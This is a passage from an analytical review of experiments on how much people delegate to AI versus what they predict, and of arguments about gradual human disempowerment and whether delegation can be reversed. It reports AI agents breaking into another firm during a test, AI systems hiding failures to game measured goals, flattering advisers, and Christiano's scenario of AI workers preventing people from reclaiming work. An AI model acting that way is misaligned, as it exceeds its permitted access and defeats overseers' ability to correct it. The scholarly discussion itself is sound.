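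Under such a ban, managers can still defer heavily to software. It can measure a warehouse worker's speed, rank her against her colleagues and recommend firing her, as long as a manager makes the decision. If managers overrule the software as rarely as the Polish job-centre staff did, the ban will save few jobs. A manager who knows the worker may do better, as the child welfare staff in Allegheny County did.

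The law can bind competing employers at the same time, which a worker's stated preference can't do. A warehouse owner in Los Angeles who wants a person to decide on dismissals no longer has to worry that a nearby rival will save money by leaving them entirely to software.

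## Experiments that compare what people say with what they do, 2023 to 2026

Hospitals, parliaments and streaming services keep records of what people handed over, but hardly anyone asked those people beforehand about the same task. Since 2023, several research groups have run small experiments that come closer to doing so. The tasks are modest and most take a few minutes, but the researchers know what people said, what advice was on the screen, and what people did with it.

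### Preferring an adviser and using one

Himmelstein and Budescu asked people which kind of adviser they preferred when forecasting world events, and measured how far each kind of advice moved their forecasts. People preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In a second study, they preferred a mixture of the two on both subjects. These preferences did not affect how persuasive they found the advice, which depended mainly on how far it was from their first estimate and how confident the adviser was.

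Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, found a similar mismatch when they asked people how an AI adviser should be built. In each of 40 rounds, their 216 British participants read 12 facts about a patient or a football match and judged whether the patient had heart disease or whether the home team had won. They earned 20p for each correct answer. Whenever a program that used six of the 12 facts produced a different answer, participants saw it and could switch.

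Half the participants chose how the program's six facts would be selected. They picked a combination of experts and an algorithm in 48% of choices, experts alone in 32%, and an algorithm alone in 20%. The other half were assigned one of these methods at random. The program actually used the same six facts whichever method was named, so its advice was the same too. Participants switched to its answer in about 45% of disagreements, with no statistically reliable difference between the named methods. Those who had chosen their method followed the advice no more than those who hadn't.

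Kornowicz and Thommes conclude that people relied on all three methods equally, which is a little too strong. Their estimates are compatible with the expert label changing the switching rate by anywhere from about −3 to +11 percentage points compared with the algorithm label. Participants could also see which six facts the program used, so even someone who generally prefers experts had little reason to reject a sensible list because an algorithm picked it.

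Neither experiment tests self-prediction, because nobody forecast how often they would follow advice, and a person can prefer a human adviser without expecting to ignore a program. But many surveys ask for this kind of preference, and these results suggest that the answers are a poor guide to how often people follow a program's advice. The British participants also deferred too little. When they disagreed with the program, they were right 47% of the time using their own judgement, but would have been right 62% of the time if they had always switched to its answer.

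### Simple tasks with a chatbot at hand

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing whether people hand over more than they say they would. They wrote 12 pairs of tasks, each with an easier and a harder version, and people could finish any of the 24 in under five minutes without help. In one pair, people added 27 and 56 in the easier version and seven numbers in the harder one. Other tasks included finding a misspelt word, naming an Olympic medallist, writing a thank-you message, and saying whether to divert a runaway trolley.

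In the first experiment, 498 Americans, chosen to represent the adult population, each did four tasks. A chatbot running GPT-4o was directly below the answer box. People could ignore it, and the researchers counted anyone who sent it at least one prompt as having used AI. The stated rates of AI use came from 600 people recruited for a second experiment, who read the tasks without doing them.

| Tasks | Said they would prefer AI's help | Used AI | Difference in percentage points |
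|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 33% | 47% | 14 |
| The 12 easier ones | 20% | 38% | 18 |
| The 12 harder ones | 46% | 57% | 11 |

Across five tasks, an average of 2.3% of people said they would prefer AI's help, but between 21% and 54% used the chatbot, depending on the task. The 54% used it to find another word for "enjoy", and more than a fifth used it to work out which day comes two days after Monday.

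Yu and colleagues call the 33% a predicted rate, but they asked people "how would you prefer to complete it?" and offered two answers, alone or with an AI model's help. This measures preference rather than prediction, and people who preferred to work alone may still have known that they would use a chatbot if one was in front of them. The prediction gap would have been 2 points if people had forecast a rate of 45%, and 17 points if they had forecast 30%.

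The result therefore shows that people use AI on simple tasks more than they say they would like to, but it only suggests that they fail to predict this. The evidence of that failure is stronger for the five tasks where the smallest share of people said they wanted help. For example, almost nobody wanted help finding a synonym, and it seems unlikely that half the participants would have predicted asking for it anyway.

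Yu and colleagues took stated preferences from a separate sample, so they can compare only averages. If the two samples were alike, at least 14 of every 100 choices went against what the same people would have said, as did about half of the choices about the synonym. The true number could be higher, because mismatches in opposite directions cancel out in the averages.

The two samples also faced slightly different situations. People who imagined getting "the help of an AI model" may have pictured opening another program, which is more trouble than typing into a box already on the page. Some people used the chatbot only to check an answer, or out of curiosity. A person who works out that 27 and 56 make 83 and then asks the chatbot to confirm it counts as a user, though she has handed over very little. The researchers didn't control how motivated people were, and people who take surveys for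 money have some reason to get through them with as little thought as possible. All of this could make the difference look larger than it would be in ordinary life.

### The time and effort people expected to save

The second experiment by Yu and colleagues measured whether AI was worth using on these tasks. They randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks each, either alone or with the chatbot, and timed them with a hidden clock. People rated their effort from 1 to 7. The researchers compared the results with estimates from the people who had only read the tasks.

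| | Alone, expected | Alone, actual | With AI, expected | With AI, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in seconds | 99.0 | 93.7 | 43.3 | 86.2 |
| Effort (1 to 7) | 2.66 | 2.36 | 1.76 | 1.74 |

People expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5, a saving small enough to be due to chance. They predicted their time without AI fairly accurately but badly underestimated their time with it. Writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds, even though people copied 41% of the prompts from the instructions. AI saved time on six of the 24 tasks, including about 90 seconds on a five-sentence product review. It made people 10 seconds slower on the easy tasks, partly because the AI group had to send a prompt even when they knew the answer immediately.

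The paper's claim that AI didn't save effort is less well supported. It comes from the first experiment, where people who chose AI reported slightly more effort than people who worked alone. But people who find a task hard are probably more likely to ask for help with it. The second experiment avoided this problem by using random assignment. In it, AI reduced effort by 0.62 points overall, less than the 0.90 people had expected, and made 17 of the 24 tasks feel easier.

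Overestimating the time saved helps explain why people use AI so much, but not why they use it more than they say they would prefer to. The same sample that expected AI to cut the time by more than half still preferred to do two-thirds of the tasks alone. People doing the tasks may have used AI more because the effort was now real and the chatbot was available, but the experiment can't separate those two reasons from each other or from curiosity.

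### Answers to questions people couldn't answer

If people could tell when they were deferring too much, they could correct a bad forecast as they went along. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested something close to this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline to answer six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the Italian cartoon *Momo*. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had chosen questions that the model would struggle with, and its advice was nearly always wrong.

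In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The table gives the share of questions that people declined to answer and the share they got right.

| Experiment | Payment | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
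| 1b, recorded AI answers on request | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, with reminders of the payment | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, with reminders of the payment | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, AI answers shown automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, AI answers shown automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

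With AI available, people almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They also got fewer questions right, so some of them must have given up correct answers that they already had or would have reached alone. Yet they were more confident in their answers. Among people who weren't paid for accuracy, those without AI rated their confidence at 29.6 on a scale from 0 to 100, while those with AI rated theirs at 75.9. Among people who were paid for accuracy, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5.

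Payment made people more careful. In the third experiment, participants asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions when money was at stake and 5.27 when it wasn't. They still relied on the AI far too much. At the rates in the table, a paid participant would have lost about 36 cents over the six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's readiness to decline, but none of the three experiments showed any sign of this.

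Participants who followed the wrong advice may still have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the advice being wrong rules this out. Nobody told participants that the advice was wrong or gave them the correct answers during the experiments. When the researchers gave the same questions to some of the newest models, they often answered all but the hardest correctly, so someone used to a good chatbot had reason to trust this one. The experiments show that people relied on the chatbot too much, since they accepted wrong answers, but not that they were necessarily careless.

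These ratings do show that people's confidence is a poor guide to when an AI is wrong. Judging by them, someone who intends to follow an AI only when sure it is right may feel fairly sure even when it is wrong, and could then break that rule repeatedly while believing they had kept it.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call a more general version of this behaviour cognitive surrender. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their definition as adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and letting it override one's own intuition or reasoning. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions tempt people into a quick wrong answer. People could consult an AI, whose accuracy was secretly varied. Marcoccia and colleagues report that people who consulted an AI that made mistakes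 became less accurate but more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure removed the effect.

Surrender differs from cognitive offloading, which is handing a narrow mental task to a tool. A student who uses a calculator for the arithmetic in a word problem still has to decide what to add or divide. If she pastes the whole problem into a chatbot, she may hand over that decision too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of mathematics students, uses this distinction to explain why generative AI reduced what they retained, although calculators and search engines had not.

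The explanation is plausible, but lower retention doesn't show that students failed to notice what they were giving up. A teenager who copies a chatbot's answer knows he isn't doing the problem, and he might have accurately predicted beforehand that he would copy it. To show that people hand over their judgement without realising it, a researcher would have to ask them how much of an answer was their own and compare their replies with a record of what they did.

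*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports an experiment from early 2024 in which 200 Americans planned four events, such as a camping trip and a staff retreat, with the option of reading a plan by GPT-4. The most complete plan for each event won $10. People asked for the AI's plan 81% of the time, and 126 of the 200 asked for it every time. Of the plans people wrote after seeing the AI's plan, 53% scored above 0.8 for similarity to it on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 5% of the plans by people who had declined advice scored that high.

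The researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each of the AI's plans. People who had declined the advice included that step in 30% of their plans, compared with 15% for people who had read it. But plans written with the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. GPT-4 also scored the plans, which may have favoured those that read like its own, and people had chosen whether to take advice. Still, people who read the AI's plan seem to have written much more detailed plans while becoming somewhat less alert to what was missing.

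In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. Receiving it raised their confidence in both the AI and themselves. In the first experiment, people who were more confident in their own planning were less likely to ask for advice. Someone who has just produced a good plan with AI's help may therefore feel more capable and underestimate how much help they will ask for next time.

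At the end of the first experiment, participants also rated how much in control they felt when planning events with AI. Their ratings did not reliably predict how often they had asked for advice or how closely they had followed it. So a feeling of control seems to be poor evidence of how much a person has handed over, even if the Go students who insisted they had kept artistic control were sincere.

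People check AI's work when checking is easy. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged factual claims with the help of an AI's verdict and could open the underlying evidence. They consistently used the evidence in every version of the experiment. When the AI also explained its verdict in ordinary prose, they looked at the evidence less often, but they went back to it when the explanation seemed thin or flawed. Marcoccia's participants had no such evidence beside the advice. Some apparent surrender to AI may therefore happen because people are given an answer with nothing to check it against.

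### Beliefs that do predict delegation

People's statements predict delegation better when they are asked how accurate they think the AI is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, gave 240 Americans ten rounds each of checking grammar, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. In every round, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The researchers had fixed the AI's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for travel and 90% for pictures.

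People who thought the AI more accurate delegated more, and people who were more confident in themselves delegated less. For someone with a 50% chance of delegating, the estimated chance rises to about 64% if her belief in the AI's accuracy goes from 50% to 80%, and falls to about 39% if her confidence in herself rises by the same amount instead.

Colombatto and colleagues found the same two influences on requests for advice, using a different task and a real chatbot's output. This is good evidence that people have reasons they could name for handing things over. It also fits the weak results for preferences between advisers, because someone can prefer human advice as a matter of taste and still follow a program she believes is right.

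Biswas and colleagues measured each belief moments before the decision it predicted. To predict how much they will delegate next month, people would have to predict what they will believe about the AI by then, and the same experiment suggests that this is hard. Participants revised their beliefs by about half as much as the evidence warranted, and they carried beliefs over between unrelated tasks. Someone who ended one task rating the AI 10 points higher started the next rating it 3 to 4 points higher, even though the AI might be right 90% of the time on pictures and 30% on grammar. People predicting how much grammar help they will take from an AI are unlikely to allow for how well it will have identified a photograph earlier that day.

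People's reports of their general habits seem to be much less informative. Among participants in the event-planning experiment who had used generative AI before, those who said they used it more often followed its advice slightly more closely, with a correlation of 0.16. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, so reported use accounts for less than 3% of the variation in how closely people followed the advice. In Sheeran's review, the average correlation between intentions and later behaviour was 0.53, which gives 28%.

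How often people said they used AI was not reliably related to whether they asked for advice. One reason may be that some had never thought of using AI to plan an event. To find out whether someone will delegate a task, researchers should therefore ask about that task and how well the person thinks the AI would do it.

### Effort, defaults, stakes and experience

People seem most likely to mispredict their use of AI on easy tasks. In Yu's first experiment, participants' use of AI exceeded their stated preference for it by a reliable margin on 8 of the 12 easy tasks but only 3 of the 12 harder ones. People may consider whether they want help with a long summary but not whether they want it with a sum. However, about 18% of participants used AI on all four of their tasks and 21% on none, and when the researchers excluded both groups, they could no longer be confident that the difference was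 larger for easy tasks.

Asking people whether they will seek an AI's advice doesn't cover advice that appears by default. Someone who correctly predicts that she won't consult an AI could still absorb its answers from the summary at the top of a search page. In the last of the film experiments, the AI's answer appeared without anyone asking for it, and the share of questions that unpaid participants declined fell from 35% to 1%.

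The effect of stakes is less clear. Small payments made people ask for less advice and reject more of it, so if people imagine caring about the outcome when they predict their own behavior, their predictions may be more accurate for serious decisions than for trivial ones. But the British trial of personal advice found no reliable difference between how often people followed high-stakes and low-stakes advice, and 10 cents is a poor stand-in for the stakes of a decision about one's health. People in the British trial also had less reason to resist the advice, because it was mostly sound, whereas the film advice was mostly wrong.

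In Yu's third experiment, experience with AI made people's judgement of the tool worse. The researchers had 592 people start with two tasks that they had to do with AI, two that they had to do alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks and could choose whether to use AI. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although it was faster for easy tasks. People who had started alone were no less likely to use AI than those who had filled in the questionnaire.

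This carry-over could also explain part of the 14-point difference in the first experiment. The people who did the tasks did four in a row, and anyone who used the chatbot for a hard one would have been more likely to use it again for an easy one. The people who stated preferences considered each task without having just used AI for another.

Biswas's participants did slowly learn from experience, probably because they saw the right answer after every round. Yu's participants weren't shown how long they took, so they couldn't check their impression that the AI was quick. Most everyday use is more like Yu's experiment, because people rarely do the same job with and without AI to see which is faster.

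These experiments don't show what happens over months. Yu and colleagues measured the carry-over within minutes, and it might fade by the next morning or grow into a habit. The British trial followed the same people for only two or three weeks. Researchers have not yet asked people to forecast their use of AI on specified tasks and then logged what the same people do for a year. Such a study would also need a comparison group that makes no forecast and a record of every change in the software.

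## What under-predicted delegation would mean for long-run human influence

If people hand over much more to AI than they expect, and keep doing so for decades, how much influence they would lose over their institutions depends on why they have that influence now.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments, markets and cultures have served people reasonably well partly because these systems could not run without them. A government needs wages to tax, officials to carry out its orders and soldiers willing to obey. A company needs workers and customers. A song or a religion needs people who pay attention to it and pass it on. People also influence these systems openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but a vote carries more weight when the government also needs the voter's work.

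AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' taxes and labor. Once machines do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing the companies that own them, and it can use machines for its paperwork and much of its policing. Elections could continue, but ministers would have one less reason to care what voters want.

Competition speeds this up. A company that keeps people in charge on principle may lose business to a cheaper rival, and a country that does so may fall behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues also expect investment in human skills to fall as the future value of human work becomes less certain, which would make people even less useful.

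When one system stops serving people, they usually use another to correct it, as when voters demand laws against a monopoly. But companies can use their wealth to influence those laws, and voters who get their news and opinions from machines may not see what to object to. So when people lose influence over one system, the others become harder to repair, even if no AI seeks power.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future with rentier states, which live on oil income and so depend little on their citizens' work. The comparison is useful, though the paper overstates it by claiming that most people in countries such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Many Saudis live comfortably but have almost no say in their government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and stayed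 one, so institutions can outlast some of the conditions that produced them. It still needs most of its citizens to work, though, so it is only a partial test.

Six years earlier, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019), calling it "going out with a whimper". He argued that machine learning is good at goals that people can measure quickly, such as reducing reported crimes, and worse at the goals behind them, such as preventing crime. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints may get fewer of them because the system hides failures or discourages people from complaining. In his scenario, people notice and fix the early problems, but the systems eventually become too complex for human reasoning to correct. Christiano thought some countries might slow down but would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

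Kulveit's argument relies less on bad measurement, since even machines that do exactly what their owners ask could make everyone else unnecessary.

Sharma and colleagues add that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI working alone. If those teams win because they are faster, but their members have let the AI's judgement replace their own values, important work could stop reflecting what people care about. Employment figures would not show this change, because people would still appear to be doing the work.

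### Where willingness comes in

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes a future in which people "voluntarily grant" AI more and more power. But people can each act voluntarily and still produce an outcome that none of them wants, even if they all foresee it.

Two hypothetical insurance companies each make £10 million a year if both keep people in charge of claims. If both hand claims to AI, a price war passes the savings on to customers and each makes £8 million. If only one does, it makes £12 million and the other makes £5 million. Each company earns more by delegating whatever its rival does, so both delegate and end up £2 million worse off than if neither had. Their customers may be better off, which is one reason the arrangement would last. Competition alone can therefore produce the result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if both companies' managers predict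 the outcome exactly.

An accurate forecast can still help these managers, because it gives them a reason to ask for a law binding both companies before either has dismissed its claims staff. Such a law is one of the few ways out of the competitive trap. Under-prediction removes this option, because managers who sincerely believe they would never hand over claims see no need for the law.

Under-predicting delegation also delays safeguards. A parliament that expects its agencies to hand over 5% of their decisions each year will think it has ten years before they have handed over half, but it has only five if they hand over 10% a year. The European Union's AI Act took three years to go from proposal to adoption, and many of the duties in it start later still.

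People can also over-predict delegation. Hospitals handed over far less of radiology to AI than Hinton forecast, and a government that had acted on his forecast would have imposed costly safeguards against something that did not happen. The case for acting early therefore depends on the size and direction of the prediction error, and both probably differ between fields.

### Five reviewers

A hypothetical example shows how a forecasting error can spread through an institution. A benefits agency has five officials check every decision its AI system recommends. Any official who reads a wrong recommendation will catch it, so a mistake gets through only if all five approve it unread. The agency expects each official to approve 30% of recommendations without reading them.

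If the officials' lapses are independent, the chance that all five lapse on the same case is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If each official actually passes 50% of recommendations unread rather than 30%, the chance rises to about 3.1%, roughly thirteen times as high. The agency would then need nine reviewers instead of five to be as safe as it had planned.

But the officials may not lapse independently. They may all be rushed in the same week, all read the same AI-written summary, or each assume that the other four are being careful. The table gives the chance that a wrong recommendation gets through under different assumptions.

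| When the five officials lapse | Each lapses 30% of the time | Each lapses 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.24% | 3.1% |
| Together in one case out of ten, otherwise independently | 3.2% | 7.8% |
| Always in the same cases | 30% | 50% |

In the middle row, the officials act identically in a tenth of cases, when they either all read the recommendation or all pass it. This dependence raises the failure rate to 3.2%, about as high as the 3.1% that results from the whole error in the forecast. If the officials always lapse together, the failure rate is more than 120 times what the agency planned for, even though it predicted each official's behaviour perfectly, and adding more officials of the same sort would not help.

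Better self-prediction would therefore solve only part of the problem. An official who knows she passes 30% of files unread still doesn't know whether her colleagues pass the same ones. The film experiments suggest colleagues often might, because nearly everyone with access to the AI's wrong answers stopped saying they didn't know.

The same arithmetic applies to institutions that check one another. Courts, auditors, newspapers and opposition parties can each catch a government's mistake. If all of them consult the same few AI models, a false claim that gets past one institution will probably get past the rest.

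The agency could catch far more errors by having one reviewer work differently. Suppose four officials all lapse at the same time, in half of cases, while the fifth must write down her own decision before she sees the AI's. Even if she misses one error in ten, mistakes get through 5% of the time instead of 50%. She needs more time than her colleagues, so a manager looking for savings would probably cut her post first.

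### Whether people will go on paying for people

Some economists think people will always want other people to do certain jobs, which would keep humans in paid work and public office however good machines become. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) calls these "nostalgic jobs", where people hire a human because she is human, even if a machine could do the work better and more cheaply. Its examples are priests, judges and lawmakers, and the last two hold public power.

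Korinek and Juelfs take the idea seriously but point out that it rests on three assumptions. The first is that people can tell humans from machines, which the blind tests of music and writing give some reason to doubt. The second is that people will still prefer the human when the machine has an equal or better record. Korinek and Juelfs suggest that insisting on a human judge could come to seem brutish if artificial judges were more accurate and more humane. The third is that people will have enough income, from work or capital, to pay for one another's services.

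There must also be enough of these jobs. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy that needs a worker to switch the machines on every morning. Human labour is essential there, but so little is needed that competition could push wages below what a person needs to live.

Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the American think tank EIG, is more hopeful. In *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* (February 2026), he points out that inventors automated piano playing in 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. More than 200,000 people in the United States now work as musicians or composers, the highest number since 1850. Restaurants have had tablets that take orders and payments since 2013, and the country still has 1.9 million waiters.

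One of Ozimek's readers objected that the American population has grown more than four and a half times since 1900, while the number of musicians has grown only two and a half times, so musicians' share of the population has fallen by nearly half. Ozimek concedes that the human touch doesn't guarantee anyone a job, since the musicians who accompanied silent films lost theirs.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas gives a reason to expect demand for human work to grow. As machines make ordinary goods cheap, people become richer in real terms, and richer people spend more on things whose value depends on who provides them. He calls this part of the economy the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain over 75% of past shifts between sectors such as farming and services. In an experiment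 he ran with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% but that of an AI-generated one by only 21%, apparently because people assume a machine could always make another.

The economist Philip Trammell, who has written a competing essay, evidently also replied under Imas's post with a strong historical objection. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages, and people today are hundreds of times richer than they were then. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero, presumably because inventors kept creating other things to buy. AI would speed up such invention too.

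This reply seems right about the long run, because Imas's evidence compares rich and poor people who choose among the same goods. But Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it will remain substantial, mainly in rich countries. The sectors he has in mind already employ nearly 50 million Americans.

If he is right, Kulveit's argument is weaker, since a government that taxes the wages of 50 million nurses, teachers and cooks still needs them. But these workers would have less leverage than workers have had in the past. A strike by power station engineers can bring a country to a halt within hours, while a strike by waiters mostly inconveniences diners. If machines run the power stations and the ports, people may keep jobs in which they can withhold only their company and care. Nurses would be an exception, and teachers might be too.

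Judges and lawmakers have much more power than waiters only if they still make the decisions themselves, and a public preference for human judges can't guarantee that.

### Better advisers and better agents

AI could also make people more powerful. In a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson (2025) suggests that many oversight problems might disappear if everyone had an AI that actively represented their political interests. Most citizens lack the time to read planning notices or draft laws. If a tenant's AI read all of them, explained the two that affected her and filed an objection before the deadline, she would have more say than she has now. There is plenty of room for improvement, since many people in the Global Dialogues survey felt that their view would change nothing.

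Davidson argues more generally against Kulveit's conclusion. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own the companies and machines, and governments could tax AI's income at more than 50%. Truthful AI advisers would warn leaders that they were losing control, and there are few enough leading AI companies and countries that they could reach an agreement. He thinks the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) or end with a small group of humans in control. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

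That is a strong reply to the claim that every human would lose influence, but if a few dozen owners and officials keep control, nearly everyone else has still lost influence. Davidson accepts this and treats gradual disempowerment as a useful way to think about how power becomes concentrated.

David Duvenaud, who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with Kulveit, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that competition would undermine people even if each person's AI were perfectly loyal. A tenant's AI adviser can truthfully tell her she is losing bargaining power, but it can't make anyone need her work. Her landlord will also have an adviser, probably a better one. Duvenaud is also sceptical that ownership protects people. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but most of the new wealth went to other people.

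People would also have to choose truthful advisers and listen to them. The user ratings in Sharma's study suggest that many would choose flattering ones instead. Davidson describes a similar future while trying to make the best case for the theory he criticises. In it, people profit from AI that doesn't fully serve their interests, come to prefer advisers that play down the loss, and ignore rigorous studies showing that those advisers mislead them.

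He also asks whether handing over decisions is bad at all. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and he thinks that refusing to hand over control to a wiser AI could be a grave mistake. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) is sympathetic to both sides. He has previously argued that people should hand more decisions to AI, based on the research that began with Meehl, but he can also see competition pushing humans out of the loop completely.

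Both of his views can be true. A hospital may be right to use a program that predicts infections better than its doctors do, and so may a thousand other hospitals. The harm that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes from the combined effect of such decisions, much as a fishery can collapse even when each fisherman makes a sensible choice about his own catch.

The objection does show that the amount people delegate is a poor measure of what they have lost. Someone who hires a good lawyer hands over nearly all the decisions in her case, but she stays in charge as long as she can judge the result and dismiss him. If she knew beforehand how much she would leave to him, there is no prediction gap either. She loses control when there is no other lawyer to hire and she can no longer tell whether he is any good. Christiano's worry about measurement applies here too, because an agent that does better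 on whatever the client can measure will look better to her whether or not it is better overall.

### Whether people could take the work back

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way of restoring it, so dependence alone is not enough. Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves people time to respond, and that they will understand it much better once it has begun, they can use AI to help, and more of them will want it fixed as it harms more people.

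People have already reversed some handovers. Poland abolished its program that sorted unemployed people. According to Imas, Starbucks spent years automating its cafés, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per shop.

In the summer of 2026, AI companies also showed that they could halt some of their work. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into another AI firm, Hugging Face, during a test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned training run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering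 its most capable models and promised to resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*.

These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes stopping impossible, since few companies compete harder than these two. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted AI progress, and the pauses give that criticism some support. But the pauses were brief or partial, and each company decided for itself when to stop.

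The pauses are also limited evidence about whether delegation can be reversed. Stopping a training run delays a new system, but it doesn't return any work to people, and customers keep using existing systems. OpenAI's September pause came closer to a reversal because it also covered the use of the company's most capable models with tools, so its engineers presumably had to take over some work from agents. They could do so because they still worked there and had the skills.

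A hospital that no longer employs anyone who can read a scan could not pause in the same way. Starbucks can train a barista in weeks, but an American radiologist needs about nine years of training after college. Imagine a country with 1,000 specialists, 4% of whom retire each year, that closes its training programme because AI does the job. Ten years later it changes its mind. It has about 665 specialists left, and by the time the first new ones qualify, nine years after that, it has about 460. It would also have fewer people to teach them. (These figures are invented except for the length of the training.)

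Organisations can also lose the ability to take work back from AI while keeping all their staff. If agents have written most of a software company's code and nobody has read it, the company's engineers can't take it over quickly. This risk is more than theoretical, because the share of code changes that colleagues review has fallen.

Christiano thinks delegation eventually becomes impossible to reverse. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating to 100 billion AI workers. By then people would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back. That scenario is far more extreme than anything in the evidence so far. People would lose the skills and staff to do the work themselves much earlier, even if the AI workers never resisted.

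Davidson's advice to deal with problems as they emerge is therefore sound for work that people can relearn quickly, but risky for work that takes ten years to learn, because a shortage of skilled people may become obvious only when someone tries to take the work back from AI.

### Remedies and the self-knowledge they require

People who expect to be tempted can set limits in advance. *Token Taxes* proposes this for governments, arguing that they must pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. To set such limits, lawmakers have to foresee both that they will be tempted and where the limit should be. Those who most underestimate their future delegation will see the least need for a limit, and those who do set one may set it in the wrong place. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by tying a limit to an event instead of a forecast, for example with a law that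 suspends a program if officials stop catching its known errors.

Reserving posts for people requires less self-knowledge, because a legislature can decide that only humans may serve as judges without predicting how much any judge will defer to software. Such a law would also protect "nostalgic jobs", which people keep because the public prefers humans in them, in case that preference fades. But a judge may still defer to the software. The human oversight rules in the AI Act and California's ban on firing by AI alone have the same weakness. A reserved post protects human judgement only if the person holding it has enough time to form their own view, which makes the post expensive. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

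Periodically working without AI maintains people's skills whether or not they foresaw needing them, so it depends very little on how well they predict what they will delegate. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that operators who handle only the exceptions get little practice for them. For a similar reason, the American aviation regulator encouraged airlines in 2013 to have their pilots fly by hand more often.

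In medicine, regular days without AI could harm patients, as the Polish colonoscopy results suggest. Doctors could avoid that risk by practising on recorded cases with known outcomes. Their scores would also show whether they were losing the skill, long before anyone needed them to take over from the AI.

Governments could also track human influence over time, as Kulveit and colleagues recommend, and use those observations where people's predictions about themselves fail. Deciding what to track is hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong human influence), but acknowledges that a single number doesn't show how influence is distributed or which decisions people can still contest. Christiano's argument about measurable goals also applies to any such index. For example, if an agency's budget depends on how often its officials overrule its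 software, they will overrule it on trivial points.

A test that plants known errors in officials' normal workload would be harder to game, because they would have to find the errors to do well. It would also show whether five reviewers miss the same errors, which a survey of their intentions could not show.

Enforcement works even on people who mispredict their own behavior, because it changes what is easy to do. Camera checks in online Go apparently worked this way. The two insurers could both obey a law that kept people in charge of claims, and both would earn more than if they had each delegated, but the law would not bind a competitor abroad. Davidson doubts that coordination would be very hard, since only a few countries and companies lead in AI. That is true of the companies that build the models, but millions of employers and agencies use them and decide how much time their staff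 get to check the results.
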